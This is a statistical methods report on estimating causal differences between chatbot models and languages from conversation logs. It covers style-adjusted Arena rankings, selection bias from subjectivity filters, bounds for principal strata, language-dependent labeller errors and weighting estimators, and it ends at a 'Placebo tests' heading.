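In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections for votes from ordinary chats that the site had converted into comparisons. One adjusts for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left. The other adjusts for the advantage a model has when its developer also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Both features are fixed before the new answers are written, so the answers can't affect them. The regression treats them the same way as length and formatting, which are post-treatment because they are features of the answers themselves.

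*RSI Arena* shows how much a comparison can depend on whether it adjusts for length and formatting. Ten AI agents each trained the same base model into an assistant, and people compared the results with NVIDIA's own version. NVIDIA's model led the best of the ten by 1,182 points to 1,161. After this adjustment, the scores were 1,095 and 1,094. People did prefer NVIDIA's answers, and the adjusted scores suggest that length and formatting account for nearly all of that preference.

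The style weights were unstable. Bold text had a weight of 0.223 in the first round of voting and −0.007 in the second, which used retrained models. The adjustment depends on these weights, and the first round had only about 800 usable votes.

The meaning of the adjusted scores remains unclear even with a much larger data set. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Controlling for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48.

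The controls made the ranking agree less with a measure of ability. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of capabilities, compared with 0.70 after controlling for formatting alone and 0.64 with the full set of controls. If the controls had removed only a distraction, the correlation might be expected to rise. The drop isn't decisive, because popularity and ability are different things. But it is consistent with better models also writing longer and better organized answers, in which case the controls remove some of their merit along with the padding.

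### What it takes to estimate a direct effect

The adjusted estimate equals the direct effect only if nothing unrecorded affects both the mediator and the outcome (γ = 0 in the notation above). Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because only the model is randomly assigned, not the length of the answer or the user's next message. This condition is part of an assumption that Montgomery and colleagues call sequential ignorability.

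In Arena's votes, a user's request can affect both the tone of an answer and whether it wins. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds emoji and the tone of the answers to the style features. Answers with a very negative tone beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. An analyst who took this as the effect of harshness would wrongly conclude that people in general prefer insulting answers.

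Completeness creates a similar problem for length. An answer that covers more of the question tends to be both longer and better, so part of the weight on length reflects completeness. The regression then over-penalizes models that write long answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The problem is more serious in *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences between models. Its style features include the presence of citations, which a clinician may reasonably regard as part of a good answer.

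For values expressed in chat, adjusting for everything the model received would be enough in principle, but a label such as "family loyalty" captures only a small part of that. If labels from the first message explained half of the variation in openness, the adjusted estimate in the running example would rise from −0.05 to 0.00, still below the direct effect of 0.10. When the outcome is the user's attitude afterwards, adjusting for even the full text is not enough because, as Fresh and Shin point out, people with identical conversation histories can still differ in ways that affect how they respond.

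The model may also affect the common causes. Model A's first reply might change both how much the user confides and how many practical details they give, and the details could influence the warmth of the next reply. Adjusting for the details would remove part of the direct effect from the estimate, but leaving them out would bias the estimate. Sequential g-estimation avoids both problems, but only if the analyst has measured all the common causes.

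The regression must also have the right form. A single weight for length assumes that extra length matters equally for short and long answers, but Zilinskas and colleagues found that it mattered more for short ones. A one-standard-deviation advantage in length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, compared with 6% among longer ones. The two models' answers also need to overlap in length, or the comparison relies on the regression's extrapolation instead of actual answers of similar length.

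Even a correct direct effect may hold only at one response length. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) asked five open-weight models to argue about everyday dilemmas and public issues, starting with the arguments for the values they preferred. A model's order of values when it gave five arguments only weakly matched its order when it gave ten or twenty. The models were small and are now old, and the order of arguments is an indirect measure of values. Still, one model could express more warmth than another in 100 words and less in 500, and a regression with a single coefficient for the model would average the two differences.

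Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating bias from quality requires an experiment that changes an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side until someone runs such an experiment.

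## How choosing which conversations to count creates differences

Filtering conversations before comparing models can condition on the models' own effects, even without a regression. Keeping only the conversations with a certain label amounts to adjusting for that label and looking at one group. If the replies affect the label, they also affect which conversations remain, so two models that received identical requests can end up with different mixes of requests after filtering.

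Studies of conversation logs often exclude much of their data. Huang and colleagues (2025), for example, discarded 56% of their main sample because those conversations didn't call for subjective judgment.

### The subjectivity filter

The filter prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to read each conversation's transcript and rate, on a four-level scale, how much subjective judgment the task required of the assistant. The lowest level covers questions with a verifiable answer, such as the capital of France, and the highest covers questions that depend entirely on the person, such as whether to change careers. Conversations rated at the top two levels passed.

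In the week from February 27 to March 6, 2025, 62.1% of Claude 3 Opus conversations passed, compared with 43.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Opus sample was much smaller, but its 14,841 conversations are still far too many for chance to explain a gap of 19 percentage points.

Perhaps people asked Opus for different things. Huang and colleagues report that Opus's most common tasks were writing academic papers (17.2%) and fiction (15.3%), which they describe as subjective work. But those shares seem to describe only conversations that passed the filter, so they are an imperfect guide to what all Opus users wanted.

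Or the replies may have changed the rating. Suppose a user asks which of two laptops has the longer battery life. One model gives only the figures, while the other also asks what the user needs a laptop for and ends up recommending one. The first conversation looks factual and the second looks subjective, although both began with the same question. This could happen because Haiku was instructed to classify a conversation that moved from facts to interpretation by whichever predominated.

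The first explanation probably accounts for most of the gap. The prompt asks what the task required, and its examples are all user requests, so a labeller that followed the instructions closely would pay little attention to the model's reply. But the published figures don't show how much the replies contributed. Human reviewers agreed with the filter's decision to keep or drop a conversation in 97.8% of the 90 cases they checked, but they were also judging whole conversations, so they could have agreed with a rating even if the reply had changed it.

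Rerunning the filter on first messages alone would help show whether the requests differ. If Opus still led by 19 points, they must differ. If the gap shrank, the replies might be responsible, or the first messages might contain too little information to tell the requests apart. A cleaner test would give both models the same requests and filter the resulting conversations.

The 2026 values study also used only subjective conversations. Anthropic says that in these conversations the user gave Claude a subjective task, so the filter seems to have judged the user's request. The Decoder says that Claude had to weigh tradeoffs or make subjective judgments, which is closer to the 2025 prompt. The final sample contains the same number of conversations for each model, so readers can't tell from its size whether one model's conversations passed the filter more often.

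### A false difference between identical models

Suppose two models receive the same 1,000 requests. Both respond warmly to 60% of the 400 personal dilemmas and 20% of the other 600 requests, which are borderline questions like the one about laptops. Each model is therefore warm in 240 + 120 = 360 conversations, or 36%.

All the dilemmas pass the filter with either model. Model A sticks to the facts on borderline questions, so only 100 of those conversations pass. Model B tends to add advice, so 400 pass. Within the borderline group, warm and cool conversations are equally likely to pass.

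| | A: passed | A: warm | B: passed | B: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | 400 | 240 | 400 | 240 |
| Borderline questions | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| Total | 500 | 260 (52%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |

Model A now looks 12 points warmer than Model B. The whole gap comes from the mix of requests, because dilemmas make up 80% of A's remaining conversations and 50% of B's. Warmth differs by 40 points between the two kinds of request, and 30% of 40 points is 12.

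In this example, the analyst could remove the false difference by comparing the models within each kind of request, since both are warm in 60% of the dilemmas and 20% of the borderline conversations that passed the filter. That doesn't work if warmth affects which conversations pass. Suppose a warm reply makes a borderline conversation look more like personal advice, so that 60 of A's 100 borderline conversations that pass are warm instead of 20, while B's share stays at 20%. Adjusting for task then leaves a gap of 40 points, even though the task label is correct and the models are still identical.

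### Other ways of dropping conversations

Analysts often require a minimum conversation length because very short chats contain little to label. But Kireyev's data suggest that users are often less likely to write again after a refusal. Suppose model A refuses 20% of risky requests and model B refuses 10%, and 60% of users write again after an answer but only 45% after a refusal. If the analyst counts only conversations with at least two user messages, the refusal rate on the first reply becomes 16% for A and 8% for B. The rule has removed some of the difference in caution the analyst wanted to measure. The users who remain after a refusal are probably also more persistent than average.

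Dropping abandoned chats causes a similar problem, and abandonment is harder to interpret. Someone who leaves after one reply may be annoyed or may have got what they came for. An analyst who treats every one-reply chat as abandoned will drop many of the best conversations from a model that answers fully the first time.

Many chat products let users regenerate an answer they dislike, and an analyst may keep only the final version. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are curt, and users regenerate half of the curt ones once. Then 15% + 0.15 × 30% = 19.5% of the final versions are curt. For an identical model whose users never regenerate, the figure would be 30%. Keeping the first version of each answer avoids this difference.

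An analyst who studies warmth may also remove refusals, reasoning that they aren't real answers. If model A refuses questions about medication doses and model B answers them soberly, those answers lower B's average warmth, while A's refusals are excluded. A then looks warmer because it declined requests that call for a serious tone.

User ratings select conversations by how people reacted to the reply. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found that users penalize refusals when they vote. Arena users choose between two answers, so the size of the penalty may not carry over to a thumbs-up button in an ordinary chat. But if users also rate refusals lower there, an analyst who keeps only well-rated conversations will lose a larger share of refusals than of other replies, and cautious models will look less cautious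 than they are. Users had also chosen to submit as feedback the 90 conversations used to check the subjectivity filter, so the filter's accuracy could be different on ordinary chats.

### The tone of a reply that nobody sent

Political scientists have run into the same problem in audit experiments, which test for discrimination by sending people the same request under different names. In one, White, Nathan and Faller emailed American election officials to ask what a person needs in order to vote. Officials answered 70.5% of the emails signed with a non-Latino white name and 64.8% of those signed with a Latino name. The researchers also compared how friendly the answers were.

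Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, objects to the second comparison. The names were assigned at random, but whether an official answered depended partly on the name, so the officials who answered one name may differ from those who answered the other. If the officials who ignored Latino names were also the ones inclined to write curtly, the remaining answers to Latino names would look friendlier. Coppock found that seven of 20 audit experiments on legislators and nine of 29 on employers made this kind of comparison.

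In the simple comparison, answers to Latino names were 3.5 points less friendly, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Coppock then counted every missing answer as unfriendly, the difference grew to 6 points and became significant. Counting missing answers this way measures a real effect, since every official now has an outcome under either name. However, *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (Zehavi and Nevo, 2021) points out that this approach mixes the treatment's effect on whether there is an outcome with its effect on the outcome itself.

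With the invented filter, that method would count the conversations that were both subjective and warm as a share of all 1,000 requests. This gives 26% for model A and 32% for model B. B now looks 6 points warmer, even though the models are identical and A looked 12 points warmer among the conversations that passed the filter.

### Conversations that would pass with either model

A third approach is to look for cases in which the treatment doesn't affect selection. Each request in the example belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether its conversation would pass the filter with both models, only with A, only with B, or with neither. Statisticians call such groups principal strata. Medical researchers use them when some patients die before an outcome such as memory can be measured. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects on the always-survivor* (Chen, Cui and Yang, 2024)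 calls the groups always-survivors, protected, harmed and doomed.

Model A's surviving conversations come from the groups "both" and "only A", and model B's come from "both" and "only B", so comparing all the survivors compares different sets of requests. A comparison within "both" is fair because, as *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) explains, membership is defined before the treatment has any effect. But nobody can see which group a request belongs to, because a log records only whether the conversation passed with the model the user had.

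Coppock looked for always-responders using the experiment's matched pairs of similar officials. In 719 pairs, both officials answered, and among these the Latino names received answers about 5.5 points less friendly. The estimate relies on the unverifiable assumption that each of these officials would also have answered under the other name.

Without such an assumption, an analyst can still calculate the largest and smallest effects that fit the data. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) does this by trimming. The method requires the treatment to affect selection in only one direction, a condition called monotonicity. In the example, every request that passes with A would also have to pass with B.

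All 500 of A's surviving conversations then belong to the group "both", and 52% of them are warm. Of B's 800, 500 belong to that group and 300 are extras. If the extras are all cool, the group includes all 320 of B's warm conversations, so B's rate within it is 64%. If the extras are all warm, the group includes only 20 warm conversations, so B's rate is 4%. The effect of using A instead of B in this group therefore lies between 52 − 64 = −12 and 52 − 4 = +48 points. This range includes the true value of zero but is too wide to be of much use.

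Information from before the reply can narrow the range, and Chen and colleagues note that covariates often help in this way. If the analyst knows which first messages were dilemmas, none of those conversations need trimming, because they all pass with both models, and the effect among them is exactly zero. Only the borderline questions, which are 100 of the group's 500 conversations, remain uncertain. The range for the whole group shrinks to between −12 and +4 points.

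Monotonicity is doubtful for chatbots. Model B may add advice to questions about products while model A adds it to questions about history, so some conversations would pass only with A and others only with B. Chen and colleagues show that, without monotonicity, the share of requests in the group "both" is at least the sum of the two pass rates minus one, here 0.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.3. With as few as 300 requests in that group and no information about the first message, the effect could be anywhere from −80 to +87 points. Coppock's bounds for the election officials, which also don't assume monotonicity, were similarly wide, from −66 to +65 points.

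The method gives a much narrower range when selection barely differs between the groups. Lee used it on a randomized evaluation of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Researchers can observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had one. Ninety weeks after random assignment, about 54% of the wages were missing, yet the estimated effect on wages was between 4.2% and 4.3%. The range was this narrow because nearly the same share of each group was employed then, so there was almost nothing to trim.

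The pass rates of 62.1% for Claude 3 Opus and 43.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are not close in this sense. Suppose both models had received identical requests, and everything that passed with Sonnet would also have passed with Opus. Then 31% of Opus's subjective conversations would be extras that would not have passed with Sonnet. Opus strongly resisted the user in 9.5% of its subjective conversations and Sonnet in 2.1%. Among the requests that would pass with both, Opus's rate of strong resistance could be anything from 0% to 13.7%, so the effect of using Opus instead of Sonnet could range from −2.1 to +11.6 percentage points. The lower end is far-fetched because it requires every case of strong resistance by Opus to fall among the extras. But a refusal can itself look like a subjective judgment, so some of the conversations in which Opus resisted may well have passed for that reason.

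### Filtering on the first message

Bounds are necessary when the missing outcome doesn't exist, like the tone of an unsent email or the warmth of a tenth reply in a chat that ended after two. A conversation the analyst filtered out is still in the log, so the analyst has easier solutions.

The simplest fix is to show the filter only the user's first message. The same request then gets the same rating whichever model answers it. If such a filter accepted all 400 dilemmas and a representative 250 of the borderline questions, it would keep the same 650 requests for both models, and both would be warm in 45% of them. Even a filter that made many mistakes would treat the models equally, as long as it made the same mistakes for both. Filtering this way would not remove differences between the people who chose each model.

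Selecting conversations by their opening message would exclude some that become subjective later, such as one that starts with a question about tax forms and turns into a discussion of whether to leave a marriage. The results would describe only conversations that begin with a subjective request, a narrower population than the one Huang and colleagues studied. Openings like "hello world" would need a separate rule, and keeping every conversation that starts this way is safer than using the rest of the transcript to decide.

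An analyst can recover the conversations lost to the filter by labelling everything, which at the 2025 pass rate of 44% means labelling about 2.3 times as many. Comparing the models' first replies takes even less work and can replace rules about length and abandonment, because every answered conversation has a first reply, however soon the user left.

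## Why comparing languages is harder than comparing models

Comparing languages raises most of the same problems as comparing models, and the solutions work less well. An analyst can give two models an identical first message but can't do the same for two languages, because a Hindi request and its Russian translation are different texts, and few people could have written both.

### Three questions about the same difference

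In Anthropic's study, Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and leaned towards rigor in Russian. A reader might want to know whether Claude answers the same request differently when the user writes it in another language (the language effect), whether Hindi speakers, on the whole, get warmer replies than Russian speakers (the community difference), or whether conversational norms justify the difference.

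Suppose 70% of Hindi conversations and 30% of Russian ones open politely. In both languages, a polite opening makes the model's replies two points warmer, and the model is also half a point warmer in Hindi regardless of the opening. If replies to blunt openings in Russian score 4 for warmth, Hindi conversations average 0.7 × 6.5 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 5.9 and Russian ones average 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6. The average difference between the two communities is 1.3 points, but only 0.5 among equally polite users.

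If the two groups differ in nothing else, the language effect is 0.5 points. An analyst estimating that effect should adjust for politeness in the first message, along with the task, the topic and anything else about the user that shapes the request. But Hindi speakers do receive replies that are 1.3 points warmer, and adjusting for politeness would remove 0.8 points of that difference. Estimating the overall difference between the two communities requires no adjustment, unless the analyst has the narrower aim of comparing people with the same task.

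Anthropic controlled for task, topic and user-expressed values, which is appropriate for estimating the effect of language. But it also concludes that users across languages "are already experiencing Claude differently", which is a claim about communities. If most Hindi speakers use Sonnet 4.6, the warmest of the three models, the replies they get are warmer on average than a sample split equally among the models would suggest. To measure the difference between communities, an analyst should weight each language's conversations by how often its speakers use each model.

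No covariate can settle whether a difference between languages is justified. Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to express, doesn't specify how those values should vary by language. Anthropic writes that deciding this would mean weighing the perspectives of the people who speak each language, and that it doesn't yet know what variation those people want. A difference may also be justified in one part of a reply but not in another. Courtesy could justify opening feedback on a business plan more gently in Hindi than in Russian, but it would be a poor reason to leave out a fatal flaw that the Russian reply mentions.

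### How people come to write in a language

A Claude user with a paid plan can change models from a menu, but most Russian speakers can't switch to Hindi. They could have "the same conversation in Hindi" only with a translator, so its potential outcome is much less clearly defined than that of the same conversation with a different model version.

Language is also correlated with country, culture, schooling and occupation, which all influence what people ask. These confound the effect of language, and adjusting for them is often impossible. Hardly anyone in Russia writes to a chatbot in Hindi, for example, so there are almost no Russian and Hindi conversations from the same country to compare. An analyst could compare Hindi with English within India, but Indians who write in English probably differ in education and occupation from those who write in Hindi. If a chatbot isn't officially available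 in a country, the people who use it in that country's language may be mostly emigrants or unusually determined.

Country is harder to classify because the model can infer it from the language. If Claude guesses that a Hindi speaker lives in India and adapts its reply, the language has affected the reply through that guess. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested a country cue separately from language. It gave Claude Sonnet 4 requests for advice in English, based on 55 items from the World Values Survey, and added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. Claude adjusted its rhetoric somewhat, but the effect on its positions was indistinguishable from zero in every country. A guess about the user's country therefore seems unlikely to change Claude's positions much, but it could still change its tone, including how warm it sounds.

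Comparing a bilingual person's Hindi conversations with their English ones controls for everything fixed about that person, but not for topic, and bilingual people often choose a language to suit the topic. If someone discusses family mostly in Hindi and work mostly in English, the model's replies will be warmer on average in Hindi even if it treats the two languages alike.

Adjusting for topic would remove that gap, but people can still use each language for different purposes within a topic. The same person might complain about their manager in Hindi and draft a memo to the manager in English, and a labeller could file both under "work". They may also write less fluently in their second language, and a model might respond to the simpler phrasing rather than to the language. *Lost in Translation* (2026) offers a way to study fluency separately, by using a model to translate prompts into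 English at controlled levels of fluency. Human raters gave a sample of 100 translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning.

The language of a conversation can be a post-treatment variable, meaning that the model's replies can affect it. A user who gets a clumsy answer in Hindi may repeat the question in English, and an analyst who labels the conversation by its most common language will then count it as English. The Hindi sample would lose some of the model's worst Hindi replies. Classifying conversations by the language of the first message prevents this, but it doesn't account for users who had already given up on Hindi in earlier conversations.

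### When the labeller's errors depend on the language

The labeller in the values study looked for values with English names, such as "warmth", in conversations in 20 languages. Politeness conventions differ between these languages. Hindi speakers routinely add "ji" to a name as a courtesy, and Russian speakers must choose between a formal and an informal "you". A labeller could mistake a routine courtesy for warmth, or miss the warmth in a blunt remark between friends.

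Errors like these do much more damage to comparisons between languages than to comparisons between models. Let p be the true share of replies that express warmth, s the share of those that the labeller catches, and f the share of the other replies that it wrongly marks as warm. The measured share is then

s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose 40% of replies in each language are warm and the labeller correctly marks 80% of them. In Russian it also wrongly marks 5% of the remaining replies as warm, so the measured rate is 32 + 3 = 35%. In Hindi it mistakes polite formulas for warmth in 20% of the remaining replies, so the measured rate is 32 + 12 = 44%. The nine-point gap comes entirely from labelling errors.

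If two models replying in Hindi are warm in 40% and 50% of replies, the labeller labels 44% and 50% of their replies as warm, so a true gap of ten points shrinks to six. As long as the labeller makes the same errors with both models, it can't create a gap between equally warm models or reverse a real one.

There is good evidence that model judges are inconsistent across languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave several judges question-and-answer pairs with the same content in different languages. The verdicts had an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review that includes this result, also describes a judge that agreed very little with people in Marathi, Bengali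 and Punjabi. Yet the review reports a rank correlation of 0.76 between chatbot leaderboards based on human judgments and those based on a model's, as one would expect if many of the errors affect all chatbots in a language alike.

These judges mostly assessed the quality of answers, which may be harder than marking whether a value is present. A low kappa also doesn't measure whether the errors favour one language. Random errors would make real differences between languages harder to detect, while errors that consistently favour one language would create false differences.

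Using Sonnet 4.6 as the labeller adds another risk, because it may share Claude's misjudgments about a particular language. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for the judge's own model family among the known biases of model judges. If that preference were uniform, it would cancel out in a comparison of languages, since Claude wrote every reply. But if training led Claude to treat lavish praise as ordinary friendliness in Hindi, the labeller probably has the same tendency and would label a reply as warm when a Hindi speaker might find it insincere.

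Errors in the user labels also matter, because Anthropic used the labels as controls. If the labeller misses more of what users express in Hindi than in English, the controls adjust for less of the difference between users in Hindi conversations, and some of the remaining difference will look like Claude's behaviour.

### The check on 800 translated conversations

According to The Decoder, Anthropic checked its labelling for this problem through manual review and a test of 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The Decoder gives no figure for how well the labels agreed, and reports that Anthropic still doesn't rule out some language-dependent bias.

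In a test like this, the labeller reads the same conversations in different languages. If the labeller found warmth much more often in the Hindi versions than in the Russian ones, the difference would have to come from the labeller or the translation, because the users and Claude's behaviour are the same in both. Close agreement between the versions would be evidence against the labeller having a large general tendency to see warmth in Hindi.

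The test is probably large enough to detect large biases. If a conversation's scores in two languages have a correlation of 0.8, the average difference across 800 translated pairs would have a standard error of about 0.02 standard deviations. If the 800 conversations were split among the eight languages, leaving about 100 pairs for each comparison, the standard error would be about 0.06. The test would still easily detect a bias of 0.38, the size of the largest gap between models, but it could miss one of 0.1.

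Agreement would be less reassuring about natural conversation, because translations from English tend to keep English habits of politeness and might leave out the Hindi courtesies that the labeller could mistake for warmth. The labels could also agree but all be wrong, for instance if the labeller misses the same kind of dry humour in every language. Testing eight languages would leave at least 12 of the study's 20 untested. The check covers only the labelling, so it can't show whether Hindi and Russian speakers made different requests.

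### What translated prompts hold fixed

Researchers can avoid differences between users by translating a fixed set of requests and giving each language version to the same model. The task, the facts and the supposed user then stay the same, and the researchers rather than users choose the language.

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026), the largest recent experiment on advice, took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum, translated them into 12 languages, and put them to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6. In one part, each model had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise. The models chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in English and 28.8% on average in the other languages, while the less direct approach rose from 52.0%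 to 57.6%. The models picked from fixed options, so a labeller's reading of their tone can't explain the shift.

Won and Hu also had the models answer the original English questions as a "native speaker" of each language. Confrontation fell only to 32.3%, so changing the language of the prompt had a larger effect than describing the speaker. To check the translations, they translated the questions back into English and measured how close the results were in meaning to the originals. When they used only the closest translations, the difference between the two methods stayed in the same direction in all 12 languages. But a measure of meaning can miss a change of tone. Someone translating a casual English question into Korean has to pick a speech level, and a more formal one might by itself lead a model to suggest a more careful approach.

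Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, studied the quality of advice. They wrote 20 questions with no cultural references, translated them from English into five other languages, and had five open-weight models answer each question ten times in each language. A judge model consistently scored answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The content also differed, since the judge could match most answers to a culture associated with their original language even after all of them had been translated into English.

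To test whether the judge simply preferred English, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally in English still scored higher. From this, they conclude that the language of an answer doesn't affect the judge's score, but their result doesn't rule out an effect. Let o be the score advantage of answers the model wrote in English, and j the advantage the judge gives to answers it reads in English. The gap is o + j before translation and o − j after it. Since the second gap is positive, o is larger than j, but j could still account for nearly half of the original gap. Both can be estimated from the same data, because o is the average of the two gaps and j is half their difference.

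Other experiments find less difference between languages. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared models' cultural attitudes in English and Chinese using Hofstede's dimensions, a standard set of scales for national cultures. GPT and DeepSeek each differed significantly between languages on two dimensions, including how much weight they gave to the long term. Most other combinations of model and dimension showed no significant difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict Won and Hu, because a model could express the same broad attitudes in two languages and still give more tactful advice in one of them.

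The blog post *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* reports a small test in which four models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 from the values study, were asked to rate social topics from 0 to 100 in four languages, 20 times each. The results were also mixed. Ratings of abortion and homosexuality were generally lower in Arabic, while ratings of democracy and free speech were fairly stable. Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi and in no other language. If the 20 attempts shared one translation, a single unfortunate phrase could have caused every refusal. Repeating a prompt averages out the model's randomness but not the peculiarities of the translation, so an experiment needs many different requests.

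Even when changing the language changes a model's answers, the new answers may not be closer to those of people who speak that language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, with native speakers correcting the translations. Telling a model to answer from a country's perspective brought its answers closer to that country's survey results than using the country's language did. Combining the two worked no better than giving the instruction in English. So a difference in a model's answers between languages isn't good evidence that the model is adapting to its users' values.

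### Why translated requests are not natural ones

All the requests in the experiments by Won and Hu and by Jain and Chopra were first written in English. English speakers wrote the forum questions about their own problems, as they would describe them to strangers. A Hindi speaker might have a different problem, or give more of the family background before asking. Translation removes these differences, which helps isolate the language effect but makes the results a poor guide to the community difference.

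Translating from English can also bias the estimated language effect, because only the English version is original. *CulturALL* (2026) instead translated culturally specific questions from 14 languages into English. Accuracy was 36.40% with the English prompts, 8.08% lower than with the originals. *CulturALL* suggests that translation may have lost some of the cultural context. Jain and Chopra found the best answers in English and *CulturALL* found worse ones, but in both cases the original language did at least as well as the translations. The tasks differ too much to conclude that translation explains both results, but neither experiment can separate the effect of translation from that of language.

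The language a benchmark is first written in also matters. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that translated benchmarks correlated at 0.47 with local people's judgments, compared with 0.68 for benchmarks written in the local language.

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) uses dilemmas originally written in Chinese by a model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, so their phrasing may still be unnatural. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that text written by language models has features typical of translated text, especially in languages other than English. Real first messages from speakers of each language would be a better starting point.

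### Crossing request, prompt and labelling language

An experiment could separate these influences by independently varying three things: the language a real user first wrote the request in, the language the model receives it in, and the language the labeller reads the reply in. With Hindi and Russian, this gives eight combinations. The researchers would collect first messages in both languages, translate each into the other, have one model answer every version, and translate each reply so that the labeller could score it in both languages.

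| What changes | What stays fixed | What the contrast estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | Original request and labelling language | The language effect, plus any effect of translating the request |
| Language of the original request | Prompt language and labelling language | The effect of what the two communities ask and how they ask it, plus any effect of translating the request |
| Labelling language | The model's reply | Labeller error that depends on language, plus any effect of translating the reply |
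| All three together | The model and the rest of the deployed system | The difference that an unadjusted comparison of first replies in logs would show |

An experiment can separate the effect of language from the effect of translation if it uses requests originally written in both languages. Suppose requests written in Hindi and translated into Russian get replies 0.05 standard deviations warmer in Hindi than in Russian, while requests written in Russian and translated into Hindi get replies 0.25 warmer in Hindi. If translation changes warmth by the same amount in both directions, the language effect is the average of the two, 0.15, and translated phrasing adds 0.10. An experiment that used only the requests written in Russian would have reported a language effect of 0.25.

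The assumption of equal effects needs a separate test, because translating into Hindi may add courtesies that translating into Russian doesn't remove. The researchers could translate some requests into the other language and back, then compare the model's replies to the original and back-translated versions. They could also ask bilingual people to rewrite requests as they would phrase them in the other language. These rewrites would sound more natural, but their politeness could change along with the language, so the comparison would include some of the differences between the two communities.

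*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) already uses the labelling contrast for English and Chinese. It changes the language of the answers a judge compares while aiming to keep their content the same. This can reveal that a labeller is inconsistent, but not which of its labels is right. Finding that out would require fluent readers to label some of the untranslated replies in each language.

The same readers could help decide whether a difference is justified. Researchers could show Hindi speakers a Hindi request with two replies, the model's original Hindi reply and a Hindi translation of its reply to the Russian version of the request. The readers would say which tone suits the request and whether either reply leaves out something they would need to know. The second question matters because people may prefer the kinder assessment of a business plan even when it leaves out the plan's main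 weakness.

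## What can be estimated from logs alone

Analysts who can't rerun conversations or decide which model people use can still use logs to estimate the total effect of changing the model, provided they adjust only for information from before the first reply. Montgomery and colleagues cite a finding by Acharya, Blackwell and Sen that as many as four in five observational studies in top journals may make the equivalent mistake of conditioning on post-treatment variables.

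### A procedure based on the first message

1. State the target. For example: how much would the average warmth of replies have changed if paying Claude.ai users in May 2026 had used Opus 4.7 instead of Opus 4.6?
2. Give the labeller only the first user message, hiding the replies and the model's name, and have it record the task, topic, tone and any values expressed.
3. Add account data from before the conversation, such as the subscription plan, country and topics of earlier chats.
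4. Check overlap, meaning that every kind of user in the target population appears in both models' logs.
5. Adjust for the labels and account data, then compare outcomes over every conversation that began in the period, including refusals and one-reply chats.

The labeller needs a "none stated" option. In *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns that Claude will make a judgment about every conversation if the question demands one. In its hypothetical example, a labeller that has to state each user's attitude to running infers that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes it. Short first messages would lead to many such guesses.

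Account data must describe the user on the day of the conversation. If someone subscribes because of a good conversation, the current database lists them as a paying customer, so their recorded plan is a post-treatment variable.

For the adjustment itself, matching is the easiest method to explain. The analyst pairs each conversation with model A with a model B conversation that has the same labels and account data, then averages the differences. With dozens of covariates, exact matches become rare, so analysts often use weighting instead. They first estimate e(C), the probability that a conversation with covariates C used model A. Each conversation then counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the model it actually used:

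effect = (1/n) Σ [ TᵢYᵢ / e(Cᵢ) − (1 − Tᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − e(Cᵢ)) ]

Here n is the number of conversations, Y is the outcome, and T is 1 for model A and 0 for model B.

In the invented logs from the start of this report, 80% of A's conversations and 20% of B's are about personal troubles, and the rest are about code. With 100 conversations from each model, e(C) is 0.8 for troubles and 0.2 for code. A's 80 conversations about troubles count 1.25 times each and its 20 about code count five times each, so both topics carry equal weight. A's weighted average is (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5 and B's is (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5, which gives the correct difference of one point. Weighting loses some precision, since A's 100 weighted conversations carry about as much information as 64 unweighted ones.

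A doubly robust estimate combines weighting with regression. The analyst predicts each conversation's outcome under both models, averages the difference, and then adds a weighted average of the prediction errors. This added term corrects the estimate when the regression is wrong but the probabilities are right, and it averages zero when the regression is right, even if the probabilities are wrong. Neither the weighting nor the regression adjusts for a confounder missing from C.

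### Placebo tests

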